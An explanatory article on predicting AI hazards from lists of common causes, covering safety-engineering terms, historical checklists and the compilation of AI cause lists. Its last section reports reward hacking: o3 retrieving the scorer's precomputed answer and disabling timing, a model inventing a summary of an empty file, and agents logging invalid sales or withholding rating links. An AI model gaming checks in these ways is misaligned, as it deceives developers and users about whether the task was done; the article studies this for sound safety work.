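# Predicting AI Hazards from Lists of Common Causes

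## Hazards, causes and scenarios in AI safety work

In hazard identification, safety engineers work out how a system could hurt someone before it does. They have done this for decades with missiles, aircraft and factory machines. AI makes the work harder because the same technique is used in very different settings. A neural network (a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than a programmer's rules) may detect pedestrians for a car, read X-rays or sort job applications, and its developers cannot foresee every situation in which it will go wrong. However, different systems often go wrong for similar reasons, such as training data that do not match the conditions of use, so developers can list these reasons and check each new system against them. How well such a list predicts hazards depends partly on what counts as a hazard, which safety engineers and AI researchers define differently.

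### Six terms and one example

For example, a car might have a camera and a pedestrian detector that its developers trained on a large collection of street photographs, very few of them taken at night.

*Harm* is injury or damage to people, property, the environment or rights, such as a woman's broken leg after the car hits her. A *hazard* is a condition or system behaviour that can lead to harm, such as the detector failing to register a person on an unlit road. This failure hurts nobody if the driver brakes in time or the person stays on the kerb. A *cause* is what produces the hazard, here the shortage of night images. A *scenario* is a described sequence of events in a particular setting that ends in harm. For example, the car leaves a village after dark, a woman in a dark coat steps out from behind a parked van, the detector fails to register her, and the driver brakes too late to avoid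 hitting her.

*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for drafters of safety standards usually called Guide 51, bases likelihood on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. An example with invented numbers shows how these factors multiply. Suppose 10,000 pedestrians cross the car's path, 1,000 of them at night. The detector misses one in 1,000 by day and one in 50 at night, and in a tenth of the misses the driver does not brake in time. That gives 0.9 expected collisions by day (9,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10) and 2 at night (1,000 × 1/50 × 1/10). Night crossings make up a tenth of the encounters but more than two thirds of the expected collisions. The detector's overall score, 99.7% of pedestrians found, does not show this concentration of risk at night.

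A *control* is a measure that prevents a hazard, makes it less likely or limits its harm. ISO/IEC rank controls in order of priority: safer design, then protective devices, then information for the user, since devices can fail and people may ignore instructions. For the detector, the developers would first collect night images and retrain it. If that was not enough, they would add a separate radar that brakes for obstacles. Their last measure would be a warning in the manual. The radar would prevent collisions without removing the cause, which is a good reason to distinguish causes from hazards.

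Not all authors distinguish hazards from causes. ISO/IEC define a hazard as a "potential source of harm". The UK's product safety regulator, OPSS, uses the same words in its lexicon of risk terms and notes that the definition is broad, covering products, substances and processes. The missing night images could themselves qualify as a hazard under this definition. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, defines a hazard more narrowly, as a condition that could lead to a mishap, and defines a "causal factor" as a mechanism that triggers the hazard.

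*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) applies the word "hazard" one step earlier in the causal chain. It defines "AI hazards" as root causes, the underlying reasons why a system cannot keep up its intended functionality. In one example, a pedestrian detector finds light-skinned people more reliably than dark-skinned people. The unequal detection is the risk, and biased training data are a possible AI hazard. The paper's list therefore contains causes rather than dangerous behaviours. For example, it includes incorrect data labels, which do no harm until a model that learned from them does something.

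| Term | In the example | ISO/IEC | Department of Defense | Schnitzer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | few night images | hazard, read widely | causal factor | AI hazard, root cause |
| Hazard | detector misses a pedestrian | hazard or hazardous event | hazard | loss of intended functionality |
| Harm | the pedestrian's injury | harm | result of a mishap | harm |
| Control | retraining, radar, warning | risk reduction measure | mitigation measure | mitigation measure |

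The sources also differ in what they count as harm. The ISO/IEC definition covers only harm to people's health, property and the environment. Schnitzer and colleagues are also concerned with fundamental rights, because a program that rejects job applicants because of their gender does harm that the older definition leaves out.

### Why nobody can list every scenario

A natural way to look for hazards is to imagine situations and work out the consequences of each. Suppose a team describes each driving situation by six features: light, weather, type of road, speed of the car, clothing of the pedestrian and whatever blocks the view. If each feature has five values, such as full sun, low sun, dusk, street lamps and darkness for light, there are 15,625 combinations. At ten minutes each, one reviewer would need about 2,600 hours, well over a year of full-time work. A seventh feature raises the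 count to 78,125, and ten features give almost ten million.

Each combination describes a single moment, but a scenario is a sequence of events. If the situation can change just once, from any combination to any combination, there are about 244 million possible sequences. That figure covers only one component of one product. A program that reads X-rays needs a different set of features, so its combinations have to be counted separately.

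This argument rules out writing down every scenario, but a team can still choose scenarios well. Most of the 15,625 combinations are dull. With six features of five values each, 25 well-chosen situations are enough to pair every value of each feature with every value of every other feature at least once. But no selection can make up for a feature the team forgot, so if nobody listed light as a feature, none of the combinations will specify night.

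The alternative is to list causes that are common in AI practice and check whether each applies to a given system. In the invented grid, two of the five light values (street lamps and darkness) occur at night, so 6,250 of the 15,625 combinations involve the kind of image that the training data lack. The team can check for this cause in all of them at once by asking whether the training data cover the conditions in which the system will work, even before anyone has thought of the dark coat or the parked van. A hospital can ask the same question about an X-ray program whose developers had images from only one make of scanner. To learn which of the 6,250 situations end in a collision, or how bad the collision would be, the team still has to reason about the car, the road and the driver.

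An item on such a list can be called a "discipline-level cause", though this is not a standard term. It is a cause that belongs to the general practice of building and using AI, so it can arise in many applications. Any hazard has a chain of causes, and how useful a cause is to other projects depends on how general it is. For example, the detector may have been trained on few night images because the vehicles that collected them drove only day shifts. That cause is specific to one project and of little use to others. A more general cause is that the training data do not represent the conditions of use, which people in other fields can check for. Something like "careless engineering" is more general still, but it is too broad for anyone to know where to look.

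Other names for much the same thing are in circulation:

- *Root cause*, which Schnitzer and colleagues use alongside "AI hazard", suggests the last link in the chain, though a persistent investigator can usually find another behind it.
- *Causal factor*, the Department of Defense term, covers hardware, software, human error and the operating environment, so many causal factors have nothing to do with AI.
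- *Risk source* comes from general risk management and is looser: it may refer to a cause, a hazard or a whole activity.
- *Safety concern* is common in research on neural networks for automated driving, usually for a known weakness of the networks or their data.

The names overlap without matching, and a list's title is a poor guide to whether its entries are causes.

### Older hazard lists

Engineers used general lists long before AI was a concern. Ericson (1969), in *System Safety Analytical Technology Preliminary Hazard Analysis*, set out a procedure for Boeing in which the analyst divides the system into small working sections, looks in each for "hazardous elements", and asks what of value each element endangers and how. One of his examples is hydrazine, a toxic rocket fuel that endangers the people who handle it. The potential accident is that they breathe the vapour, and the hazardous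 condition is unconfined hydrazine in their presence.

Ericson named checklists, experience, engineering judgement and intuition as ways for the analyst to find the hazardous elements. He printed four sample checklists, with 85 entries in total, covering general sources of trouble, energy sources, dangerous operations in manufacture and testing, and dangerous operations in a space mission. An entry such as "leakage" is reusable because it isn't specific to one vehicle. The general list mixes causes with their effects, as later lists also do. It gives corrosion, leakage and fire equal standing, although corrosion can cause a leak and a leak can cause a fire.

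Ericson wrote that no single checklist was ever really adequate, and that engineers should use several, accept the repetition between them and revise them as new hardware brought new dangers. He also wanted checklists to prompt engineers to think of hazardous elements that nobody had yet recognised.

A *preliminary hazard list* has a confusingly similar name, but it describes a single system. Under Task 201 of the Department of Defense standard, the contractor examines a new system while it is still a concept and reads the accident reports, lessons learned and safety analyses of similar and older systems. The contractor then records each potential hazard and its causal factors. In the next task, the preliminary hazard analysis, the contractor rates the severity and probability of each hazard and proposes controls. The standard dates from July 1969, and McAllister and Turner, in *Evolution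 of MIL-STD-882E*, say that individual tasks were introduced in the 1984 edition. The preliminary hazard list was already Task 201 in *MIL-STD-882C*, the 1993 edition.

An engineer brings the checklist to a system from outside, then writes down the preliminary hazard list for that system. A hazard list for a whole sector falls between the two. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of the European Union's machinery directive, which lists machinery hazards in its first annex. They present their own list as applying this idea to AI, with entries that could apply in any scenario.

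*Recording and Cataloging Hazards Information* (Stein, 1974) proposed that checklists arranged by kinds of energy could serve for any machine. Stein and his colleagues at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had found accident histories too subjective to learn from, with causes and effects mixed together. He saw energy as the common element in fires, explosions and collisions. Either a system releases energy destructively, or a critical function receives too much or too little of it. A car that loses its brake fluid is an example of the second case, because the force on the pedal no longer reaches the brake shoes. Stein offered this account as a hypothesis to test against its consequences, and he warned that a checklist does not guarantee faultless hardware.

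Physics gives engineers good reason to expect an energy transfer wherever a machine does physical damage. There is no comparable reason to expect every harmful AI failure to involve the training data, the task specification or any other listed cause. Lists of AI causes are therefore based on past failures and on what researchers know about their methods. This makes them more like Ericson's checklists than Stein's scheme, and Ericson's advice to keep revising checklists applies to them at least as strongly.

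### Lists of harms and lists of causes

Types of harm, like causes, can be listed in place of scenarios. In January 2023 the Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI) at Northwestern University brought together AI researchers, lawyers and safety engineers from other fields to discuss what a safe AI system would be. In the white paper that followed, *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond called the range of ways mishaps can harm people "too vast". They added that developers had few records of past failures to learn from, and that even a framework built on such records would help only against repeated mistakes. They proposed that the field list types of harm instead of tackling the problem system by system.

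The proposal sorts harms by who suffers them. An automated system that fires an employee by mistake harms an individual. A hiring program that learns to reject women harms a group. Recommendation systems that draw part of the public towards extremism harm society. Researchers would then map kinds of system to the harms they tend to produce, and weigh each harm by its severity and the number of people the system reaches. Finally, they would remedy harms in existing systems and prevent them in new ones. The proposal records the consensus of a workshop, and nobody had yet tried it on a system.

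For the pedestrian detector, a harm list raises questions such as whether the car could injure someone, whether it would miss some groups of people more often than others, and what would change if a million such cars were on the road. People can ask these questions without understanding neural networks, so the list suits regulators and auditors, whom Einarsson and colleagues had in mind along with developers. The list also shows how much harm the detector could do, but it gives little help with repairs, because the same collision could come from missing night images, a dirty lens or a programming error.

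An engineer with a cause list knows to check the training data before a car hits anyone. But the list alone cannot show whether the shortage matters. The same shortage in the training data for a camera that counts shoppers in a brightly lit arcade would injure nobody.

Einarsson and colleagues linked their harms to causes in broad terms. They traced harms to individuals mostly to bugs and oversights in development, and harms to groups mostly to biased data. The detector is an exception, since a gap in its data injures individuals. Einarsson and colleagues argued that harms to society more often come from systems that work correctly and reach enormous numbers of people. This is a bigger problem for cause lists, because Schnitzer and colleagues define AI hazards as reasons why a system falls short of its intended functionality. Under that definition, a video service that keeps teenagers scrolling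 for hours, as its builders intended, has no AI hazard unless the builders had made users' wellbeing part of the intended function. An auditor with a harm list would find the problem when asking about harms to society.

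## Compiling a list of causes

Compilers of a cause list first have to decide what it should cover. This determines, for example, whether the list includes a video service that keeps teenagers scrolling. They then gather candidate causes, merge duplicates, choose a level of detail, sort the entries and name someone who can act on each. Several published lists went wrong at one of these steps, so anyone compiling a new one can learn from them.

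### Setting the scope

The scope of a list sets which techniques and kinds of harm it covers and whether it includes deliberate misuse. Schnitzer and colleagues wanted a list for AI systems of every type, so they considered sectors from driving to healthcare and the concerns of developers, users, standards bodies and civil society. But they drew up the entries around one industrial project, a deep neural network (one with many layers) for detecting a dangerous kind of fault in power grids. They called the list initial, said it mainly covers causes connected with deep networks, and planned to extend it.

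Compilers can write a narrow list in terms the project team already uses, while a broad list serves more projects but gives each of them more entries to rule out. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists risk sources and countermeasures for general-purpose AI, which are models used for many different tasks. It says that some entries should also suit narrower systems and that the catalogue is not exhaustive.

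Lists of causes also differ in how they treat misuse. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, argued that AI built to do harm is the most important problem in AI safety, and his scheme has a category for it both before and after deployment. Schnitzer and colleagues give only one attack its own entry, data poisoning, in which someone adds malicious examples to the training data. This choice is sensible for a pedestrian detector, whose users have little reason to turn it against anyone, but it would be a poor one for a chatbot that answers questions about chemistry.

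A list's scope also goes out of date. NASA's *Software Hazard Causes*, topic 8.21 of the agency's Software Engineering Handbook, has more than 260 numbered entries in 12 areas, including data errors, commanding errors, timing, security and "unknown/unknowns". None of them concerns a model that learned its behaviour from examples, so an engineer who relied on this table alone would not ask about training data. NASA covers AI in a separate topic, 8.25, *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, which has a ten-item checklist instead of a table of causes and recommends keeping AI out of safety-critical work unless the responsible authority has approved a safety case.

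Topic 8.25 also includes newer dangers, such as prompt injection (text that adds unauthorized instructions to a language model's input) and "excessive agency" (a system with more power to act than its task needs). Neither has an entry on the 2023 list, so a team building an AI agent, which plans and takes actions with software tools, would have to add them.

### Gathering candidates

The research literature is the easiest place to start. Schnitzer and colleagues cite at least one publication for each of their 24 entries, so a reader can check where an entry came from. Sixteen entries have two cited publications, and two have only one.

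Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically to build *The AI Risk Repository*, a database of risks taken from other people's lists. They queried several academic databases and chose documents by rules fixed in advance. They then asked those documents' authors for further suggestions and followed references backwards and forwards. They found 43 documents at first and 65 by March 2025. Such a search makes compilers less likely to miss a known cause, but it can't show how often the cause does damage. Even if ten papers name the same cause, they may all rely on one experiment.

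Incident records at least concern things that happened. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes two lists based on such records. Li and colleagues analysed 499 publicly reported incidents with generative AI, sorting them by type of harm, how they occurred and who suffered. Stanley and Lettie, in a report for the research organisation MITRE, used 135 incidents with chatbots. Public reports are limited because journalists can usually see the harm but not the training data. Stein had a similar problem with accident histories in the 1970s.

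Hazard reports often go further, because the engineers who write them have access to the design and are expected to record causes. However, the reports contain predictions, and most of the predicted hazards may never have hurt anyone.

Experts from older fields can supply causes that AI researchers overlook. Spacecraft engineers, for example, are familiar with bit flips, in which radiation or a manufacturing defect changes a stored 0 to a 1. Yampolskiy included bit flips among the ways an AI system could become dangerous. Schnitzer and colleagues do not list them, although a neural network's learned numbers are stored in memory like any other data. In a later paper, *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues recommend that safety engineers, AI experts and experts in the field of use compile the starting list together.

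### What NASA found in its own hazard reports

In April 2026 NASA published an article about a review of software hazards common to several space programs. The reviewers used generative AI to extract every hazard with a software element from the agency's Cross-Program Hazard Tool. They report that the same types recur across Orion (a crew capsule), SLS (the rocket that launches it), Ares I (an earlier rocket design for the same capsule), Gateway (a station designed for lunar orbit) and related systems. The ten main types include wrong outputs from flight computers, commands sent to the wrong device or at the wrong time, corrupted configuration files, and identical software in units meant to back each other up. The article concludes that many of the hazards are systemic rather than specific to one program.

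This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse a list, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the programs are closely related. Two of them are rockets for the third, and the article mentions hazards that pass from one project to another. Engineers who share parts, procedures and earlier hazard reports tend to write similar new ones, so their reports could agree even if the causes were peculiar to this family of spacecraft.

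Readers also can't tell from the article how many hazards the reviewers extracted, or whether a type appeared once in each program or hundreds of times. The article doesn't describe a person checking the AI's work. This matters because a language model can make differently worded reports look more alike than they are when it sorts them into a few types.

The ten types also mix causes with effects. "Requirements, design or code defects" is one type and "erroneous flight computer outputs" is another, although the first can produce the second. Memory faults are a separate type but are also listed as a reason for the loss of flight computer outputs, so a single fault could count towards both. Some types are so broad that their recurrence is unsurprising, since any large software project has defects in its requirements, design or code. Others are too narrow to apply to many other systems. For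 example, errors in processing rate gyro data matter only in systems with a rate gyro, a sensor that measures how fast a vehicle is turning.

The review gives NASA engineers a good reason to consult older hazard reports when they start on a new spacecraft. It is much weaker evidence that causes carry over between unrelated fields. A better test of that claim would be to compile the types from Orion and SLS, then count how many of the hazards in an insulin pump fit them.

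### Merging duplicates

Candidate causes from several sources will overlap. Two of them can reasonably be merged if the same check would find both and the same repair would remove both. In slides for an invited talk, Johnson (2022) listed "incompleteness" and "rare examples" among the root causes of AI failures that arise before deployment. The first covers data sets that do not represent all scenarios, and the second covers data sets that leave out unusual ones. A data set with no unusual scenarios is also incomplete, so one check on coverage would find both. The repairs may differ, however, which is a reason to keep the two causes separate. More driving will fill most gaps in a collection of street photographs, but a team that needs pictures of a child chasing a ball into the road will probably have to stage or simulate them.

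NASA's topic 8.21 shows what happens without a merging step. The bit flip appears in five of the 12 areas. This repetition can be useful, because an engineer who works only on the operating system may read only that area. But the area for human-machine interfaces lists five entries twice, including "stale data". Repeats waste the time of people who check every line, and they make the list look more complete than it is. They can also lead to inconsistency when someone corrects one copy and forgets the other.

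Schnitzer and colleagues suggested in 2024 that compilers keep the list as a table, with a row for each combination of a cause and the stage or component it affects. Readers can filter the table for one component. A cause that affects several stages or components has several rows, but always under the same name, so that readers don't mistake it for several causes.

### Component failures and process failings

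Some candidate causes look like duplicates because one causes the other. In December 2019, Peter Ladkin told a mailing list for system safety engineers about Microsoft's list of machine-learning failure modes. Pai (2019) replied in *Failure Modes in ML* that many of the entries seemed to be failures of software components built with machine learning. Others were failures of the steps developers take to build those components, so they could cause the first kind. He asked whether it was common to combine the two.

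The question matters because "failure mode" has a narrower meaning in safety engineering. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes failure modes and effects analysis as a bottom-up method that focuses on a system's components. An engineer works out how each component can fail and what would follow. A hurried code review doesn't fit naturally into this analysis because it is not a way for a component to fail.

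Topic 8.21 has the same mixture. Its area for coding and algorithm failures includes both division by zero and inadequate peer review. An engineer can find a division by zero by testing the program, but inadequate review shows up only in the project's records. Inadequate review could also let through a division by zero along with dozens of other mistakes, so an auditor who counts problems on this list may count one lapse several times.

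It is better to keep process failings in the list and label them, since they are often the part that other projects can learn from. Schnitzer and colleagues tagged ten of their 24 entries as "procedural", meaning that these causes come from people's decisions and actions during development.

### Making an entry checkable

People compiling a list also have to decide how specific each entry should be. In topic 8.21, the area for unknowns includes "undetected software defects", and the area for coding includes "unfound defects in the software". These are true of almost every program and impossible to check, because a defect is no longer undetected once someone finds it. The unknowns heading may still remind engineers that the table is incomplete, and some of its six entries, such as undefined compiler behaviour, are more useful. A much better entry in the same table lists cyclomatic complexity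 (roughly, the number of independent paths through a piece of code) above 15 as a possible cause of trouble. A tool can measure that, and two engineers who run the tool will get the same answer.

A good entry meets several conditions, and published lists have entries that fail each of them:

- It names a cause. "Unreliability in corner cases", on the list of Schnitzer and colleagues, describes how a system behaves, and the cause may be a shortage of rare examples in the training data, which has its own entry.
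- It could arise in more than one field. NASA's entry about data from an antenna is no help to a hospital, though a general entry on corrupted inputs would be.
- Two people with the same evidence would agree on whether it applies. They may well disagree about "poor aesthetics in the screen layout", another NASA entry.
- Someone with access to the project can remove the cause or limit its effects.
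- A reader can trace it to a publication, an incident or a hazard report.

The second and third conditions are in tension, because making an entry more specific usually makes it easier to check but eventually makes it fit only one project. The 2024 paper by Schnitzer and colleagues therefore keeps the general entry and lets each project break it down. The paper calls the entries "AI safety concerns" instead of "AI hazards", following an earlier paper by Willers and colleagues. Its worked example uses the 2023 list, and it does not print a longer one. The main change is that every relevant concern must now lead to "verifiable requirements", statements that a project either meets or fails.

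The worked example is a driverless regional train, with a neural network that marks which pixels of a camera image show track. One concern is inaccurate labels, since people have to mark the track in the training images first. One person may mark only the metal rails while another marks the whole track structure. The paper turns this concern into five requirements:

1. The labelling process follows quality guidelines.
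2. The people who label the images are tested on the guidelines.
3. A human inspector reviews more than *x*% of the labels.
4. Deliberately damaged labels lower the model's performance by no more than a set amount.
5. Someone corrects or removes the images that an automatic check finds suspicious.

The fourth requirement needs an experiment. The team trains two copies of the same network, one on accurate labels and one on labels it has damaged on purpose, and tests both on accurately labelled images that neither has seen. The score is the number of pixels that both the model and the label mark as track, divided by the number that at least one of them marks. Suppose the label marks 100 pixels, the model marks 90, and 80 of these coincide. The union is 110 pixels, so the score is 80/110, or about 0.73. If PI stands for the average score over the test images, the requirement is:

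|PI(accurate labels) − PI(damaged labels)| ≤ ε

where ε is a limit that the team chose beforehand. With invented scores of 0.90 and 0.86 and a limit of 0.05, the project passes. This shows that the network tolerates the kind of damage the team thought of. It does not show that the real labels are right, and the paper notes that systematic errors are more worrying than random ones, because a network is more likely to learn them.

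The requirements are easy to check but not necessarily strict. Because no threshold suits every project, the paper leaves *x* and ε to a team of experts, and a careless team could set *x* at 1 and pass. The paper also doesn't claim that these measurements are enough to rule out a concern.

The same method can repair "bias in the training data sets", another of Johnson's root causes. "Bias" may mean unfairness to a group of people or any mismatch between the data and the world, and every data set has some mismatch, so the answer is always yes. A checkable version might read:

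| Part of the entry | Wording |
|---|---|
| Cause | The training data contain too few examples of a condition in which the system is meant to work. |
| Question | Does the training set have at least *n* examples of every condition in the operational design domain? |
| Evidence | A count of examples for each condition, repeated by someone who did not collect the data |
| When to check | Before training, and again if the conditions of use change |
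| Who acts | The person in charge of data collects more, and a domain expert sets *n*. |

The operational design domain is the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. Suppose the pedestrian detector's training set has 40,000 photographs, 400 of them taken at night, and the domain expert has set *n* at 4,000. The entry applies, and the team knows it needs at least 3,600 more night photographs. For an X-ray program, the conditions might be makes of scanner and age groups, but the wording of the entry would stay the same.

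However, if nobody wrote "night" into the operational design domain, nobody will count night photographs, and the check will pass even if there are none. The list therefore needs a separate entry for an incomplete statement of the operating conditions. Schnitzer and colleagues put this entry first in their list of 24.

### Sorting the entries

Sorting the list helps people find the entries that concern them. Yampolskiy sorted problems by whether the system became dangerous before or after deployment, and by whether the reason was a deliberate act, a mistake, the environment or the system's own development, which gives eight categories. He admitted that most of the problems would fit several categories, and he put each where he thought it most likely to occur.

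Schnitzer and colleagues sorted their entries by stage, mode and level. The *stage* of the life cycle indicates when to look for a cause: scoping (1), data collection and preparation (2), modelling (3), evaluation and deployment (4), or monitoring and maintenance (5). An entry can have several stages. The *mode* (technical, socio-technical or procedural) determines how to look. Developers can measure technical causes. Socio-technical causes also need judgement about social values, and procedural ones need a written justification that a second person reviews. The *level* is either the AI system (the software) or the whole application, including the hardware and surroundings.

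| Entry | Stage | Mode | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inadequate statement of operating conditions | 1, 2, 4, 5 | procedural | application |
| 2. Inappropriate degree of automation | 1, 4, 5 | procedural | application |
| 3. Inadequate planning of performance requirements | 1, 3, 4, 5 | procedural | system |
| 4. Insufficient development documentation | 1, 2, 3 | procedural | system |
| 5. Inappropriate transparency to end users | 1, 4, 5 | procedural | application |
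| 6. Missing hardware requirements | 1, 4, 5 | procedural | application |
| 7. Untrustworthy data source | 2 | procedural | system |
| 8. Lack of data understanding | 2, 3 | procedural | system |
| 9. Discriminatory data bias | 2 | socio-technical | system |
| 10. Harm to users' data privacy | 2 | socio-technical | system |
| 11. Incorrect data labels | 2 | technical | system |
| 12. Data poisoning | 2 | technical | system |
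| 13. Insufficient data representation | 2 | technical | system |
| 14. Problems of synthetic data | 2 | technical | system |
| 15. Inappropriate data splitting | 2 | procedural | system |
| 16. Poor model design choices | 1, 3 | procedural | system |
| 17. Over- and underfitting | 3 | technical | system |
| 18. Lack of explainability | 3 | socio-technical | system |
| 19. Unreliability in corner cases | 3 | technical | system |
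| 20. Lack of robustness | 3 | technical | system |
| 21. Uncertainty concerns | 3 | technical | system |
| 22. Operational data issues | 4 | technical | application |
| 23. Data drift | 5 | technical | system |
| 24. Concept drift | 5 | technical | system |

Eleven of the 24 entries concern data collection and preparation, more than any other stage. Only three of the 24 are socio-technical. That may reflect the list's starting point as much as the nature of AI, since it began with a program that reads voltages and currents in a power grid, which raises few questions about discrimination. All eight entries that span several stages are procedural, which makes sense because a poor early decision can cause trouble for years.

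The tags are judgements and can be incomplete. Lack of robustness, for example, is tagged only with the modelling stage, although it can also result from a narrow choice of training data. A developer who filtered the table for stage 2 would miss it.

### Naming who can act

A cause that nobody can act on is of little use on a project's list. Schnitzer and colleagues use the level tag to assign responsibility. The AI developer is mainly responsible for system-level causes, and a wider group that includes domain experts handles application-level causes. This makes the developer mainly responsible for 19 of the 24 entries, which is probably too coarse a division for a large company. For example, whoever signs the contract with a data supplier may have more influence over an untrustworthy source than the person who trains the model.

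The right person also depends on who is using the list. The company that built an X-ray program can collect images from more makes of scanner. A hospital that bought the program usually can't, but it can demand a count of the images from each scanner, or use the program only with the scanners it was trained on. An entry can name both the developer and the buyer, with a different action for each. Some risks in the database of Slattery and colleagues, such as competition between developers and failures of regulation, are beyond any project team's control and belong on a government's list or a company board's agenda.

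### How far published lists disagree

Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks in their database into seven domains, such as misinformation and system failures, and divided these into 24 subdomains. In the version with 65 documents and 1,612 risks, the average document mentioned only 8 subdomains. The broadest, by Gabriel and colleagues, mentioned 19, and some mentioned just one.

Much of this disagreement comes from differences in scope. For example, a list of risks from chatbots need not include environmental damage from data centres. The entries also differ in kind, since some are causes, such as noisy training data, and others are harms or types of misuse. Slattery and colleagues found that broad categories like "diffusion of responsibility" did not map onto narrow ones, and they ended up with two separate classifications, one for causes and one for domains. The first sorts risks by whether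 a human or an AI caused them, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether they occur before or after deployment. The researchers could not classify 31% of the entries by intention or 25% by timing, often because the original document did not include this information.

Only 13% of the entries in the database describe risks that occur before deployment, whereas 16 of Schnitzer and colleagues' 24 entries belong entirely to the first three stages of the life cycle. The two figures are compatible, because a gap in the training data arises during development and hurts people later. They suggest that most of the database describes consequences, and that someone compiling a list of causes will have to infer what led to many of the database's entries.

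These percentages are shares of the entries in the documents and do not measure how often accidents happen. They also depend on how finely each author divides a subject, since one author can raise a risk's share by splitting it into a dozen varieties. Toxic content accounts for 8% of the entries and appears in 33% of the documents. False or misleading information accounts for only 3% of the entries but appears in 37% of the documents. Risks from several AI systems interacting also make up 3% of the entries, but they appear in only 5% of the documents, or about three of the 65.

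As of August 2026, the latest version of the repository listed by the MIT AI Risk Initiative was Version 4, from December 2025, which added nine documents and about 200 risks. According to the initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the database now has more than 1,700 risks from 74 documents. Compilers can search it for candidate causes they would not have thought of. Each entry gives its source quotation and page number, so they can check whether the original document describes a cause.

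## Causes that recur across AI applications

Published lists tend to describe each cause in a sentence or two. That is enough to remind a specialist, but someone checking a system for "concept drift" also needs to know how it arises and how it appears from outside the system. Depending on the cause, the person who can prevent it may be the one who writes the specification, collects the data, trains the model, maintains it or decides how people will use it. Many of the documented cases come from hospitals, which can find out when a prediction was wrong because they record what later happens to their patients.

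### The specification

If the operational design domain leaves out night driving, the team may collect too few night photographs. The omission also affects testing and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, which are the functions Schnitzer and colleagues say suffer. The team tests the model in the stated conditions and, if it is careful, builds an alarm for inputs that look unlike them. The sign of this problem is that the model tests well, but its failures in use cluster in a condition that nobody wrote down.

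*Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* reports that models perfected on clean laboratory data do worse on the mixture of diseases and image quality found in ordinary eye clinics. NIST, the US standards institute, raises a related concern about "off-label use", which includes adapting a model trained for one domain to another.

A team can also state the conditions correctly but give the model the wrong thing to predict. The real aim is often hard to measure, so the team picks a measurable stand-in, or *proxy*. Training then makes the model better at predicting the proxy, even when the proxy and the aim differ.

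The best-known example is a program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that the program predicted each patient's health costs as a proxy for health needs. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program gave the Black patients lower scores. The paper calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of the patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking the accuracy of those predictions would not have revealed the problem. The researchers found it by comparing patients with the same score, among whom the Black patients were sicker.

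A poorly chosen performance measure can do similar damage. Johnson includes results from a thesis by Edwards (2021), who trained three kinds of model to predict whether a ship with a laser weapon would defeat a swarm of drones in simulation. When the ship shot at the closest drone first, the models were right in 30, 29 and 27 of 35 simulations. They wrongly predicted a win in two, one and none of the simulations respectively, and a commander would presumably mind that error much more than a wrongly predicted loss. The most accurate model therefore made the more serious error most often. However, the error counts differ by only one or two simulations, and when the ship shot at the armed drones first, the most accurate model made that error least often.

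### Reward hacking

A bad proxy is more troublesome with an AI agent, because the agent can often change what determines its score. The program that predicted health costs could not change those costs. *Reward hacking*, or specification gaming, means scoring well without doing the task. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines it as an action that scores highly on an evaluation but that the developers or users did not intend.

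Reinforcement learning is the most likely source. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more common. If a shortcut earns the same score as an honest solution, training reinforces both, and the model may take similar shortcuts in new tasks after release. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) applies this reasoning to science questions, where models sometimes reach the right answer by guessing and checking instead of deriving it. If the reward depends only on the final answer, guessing is always better than giving up. The paper presents this as a conjecture and proposes a controlled training experiment to test it.

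Some of the clearest cases are in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program searched the scoring software for the answer that software had already calculated, returned it and disabled part of the timing, so the program appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

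METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, one of its sets of tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it found reward hacking in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%), including all 21 runs on one task. METR thinks the difference may arise because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though those tasks may also be harder. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the behaviour, since o3 answered "no" all ten times METR asked whether its plan for the graphics program followed the user's intention.

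Models also game specifications outside programming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested models in eight invented settings, and all the leading models they tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. In one setting, a sales assistant can reach its quarterly quota only by recording invalid sales, such as a colleague's. In another, a customer service assistant has to send every customer a link for rating the conversation, and the researchers measured whether it left out the link more often for angry customers. A data entry task included an empty file, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a summary of the missing article in the format the scoring program required.

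To test whether reinforcement learning was responsible, the researchers compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further. The second model gamed the specification more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding tasks and 43% in the others. This supports the proposed mechanism, but some of the increase may reflect greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on a task to be able to cheat.

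Exploit rates vary widely between models. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploits in 13.9% of cases for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and none for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5. Developers have since released newer models, so these figures are better evidence that the cause recurs across companies than of how common it is now.

An implausibly high score is one sign of reward hacking. A more systematic check is to keep some tests hidden. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents one set of tests to work with and holds back another that measures whether the software works. A large gap between the two results suggests that the agent worked to pass the tests rather than complete the task. No method METR tried caught every case. It searched one set of runs for unusually high scores and also had another model read the transcripts, and each search missed cases that the other found.

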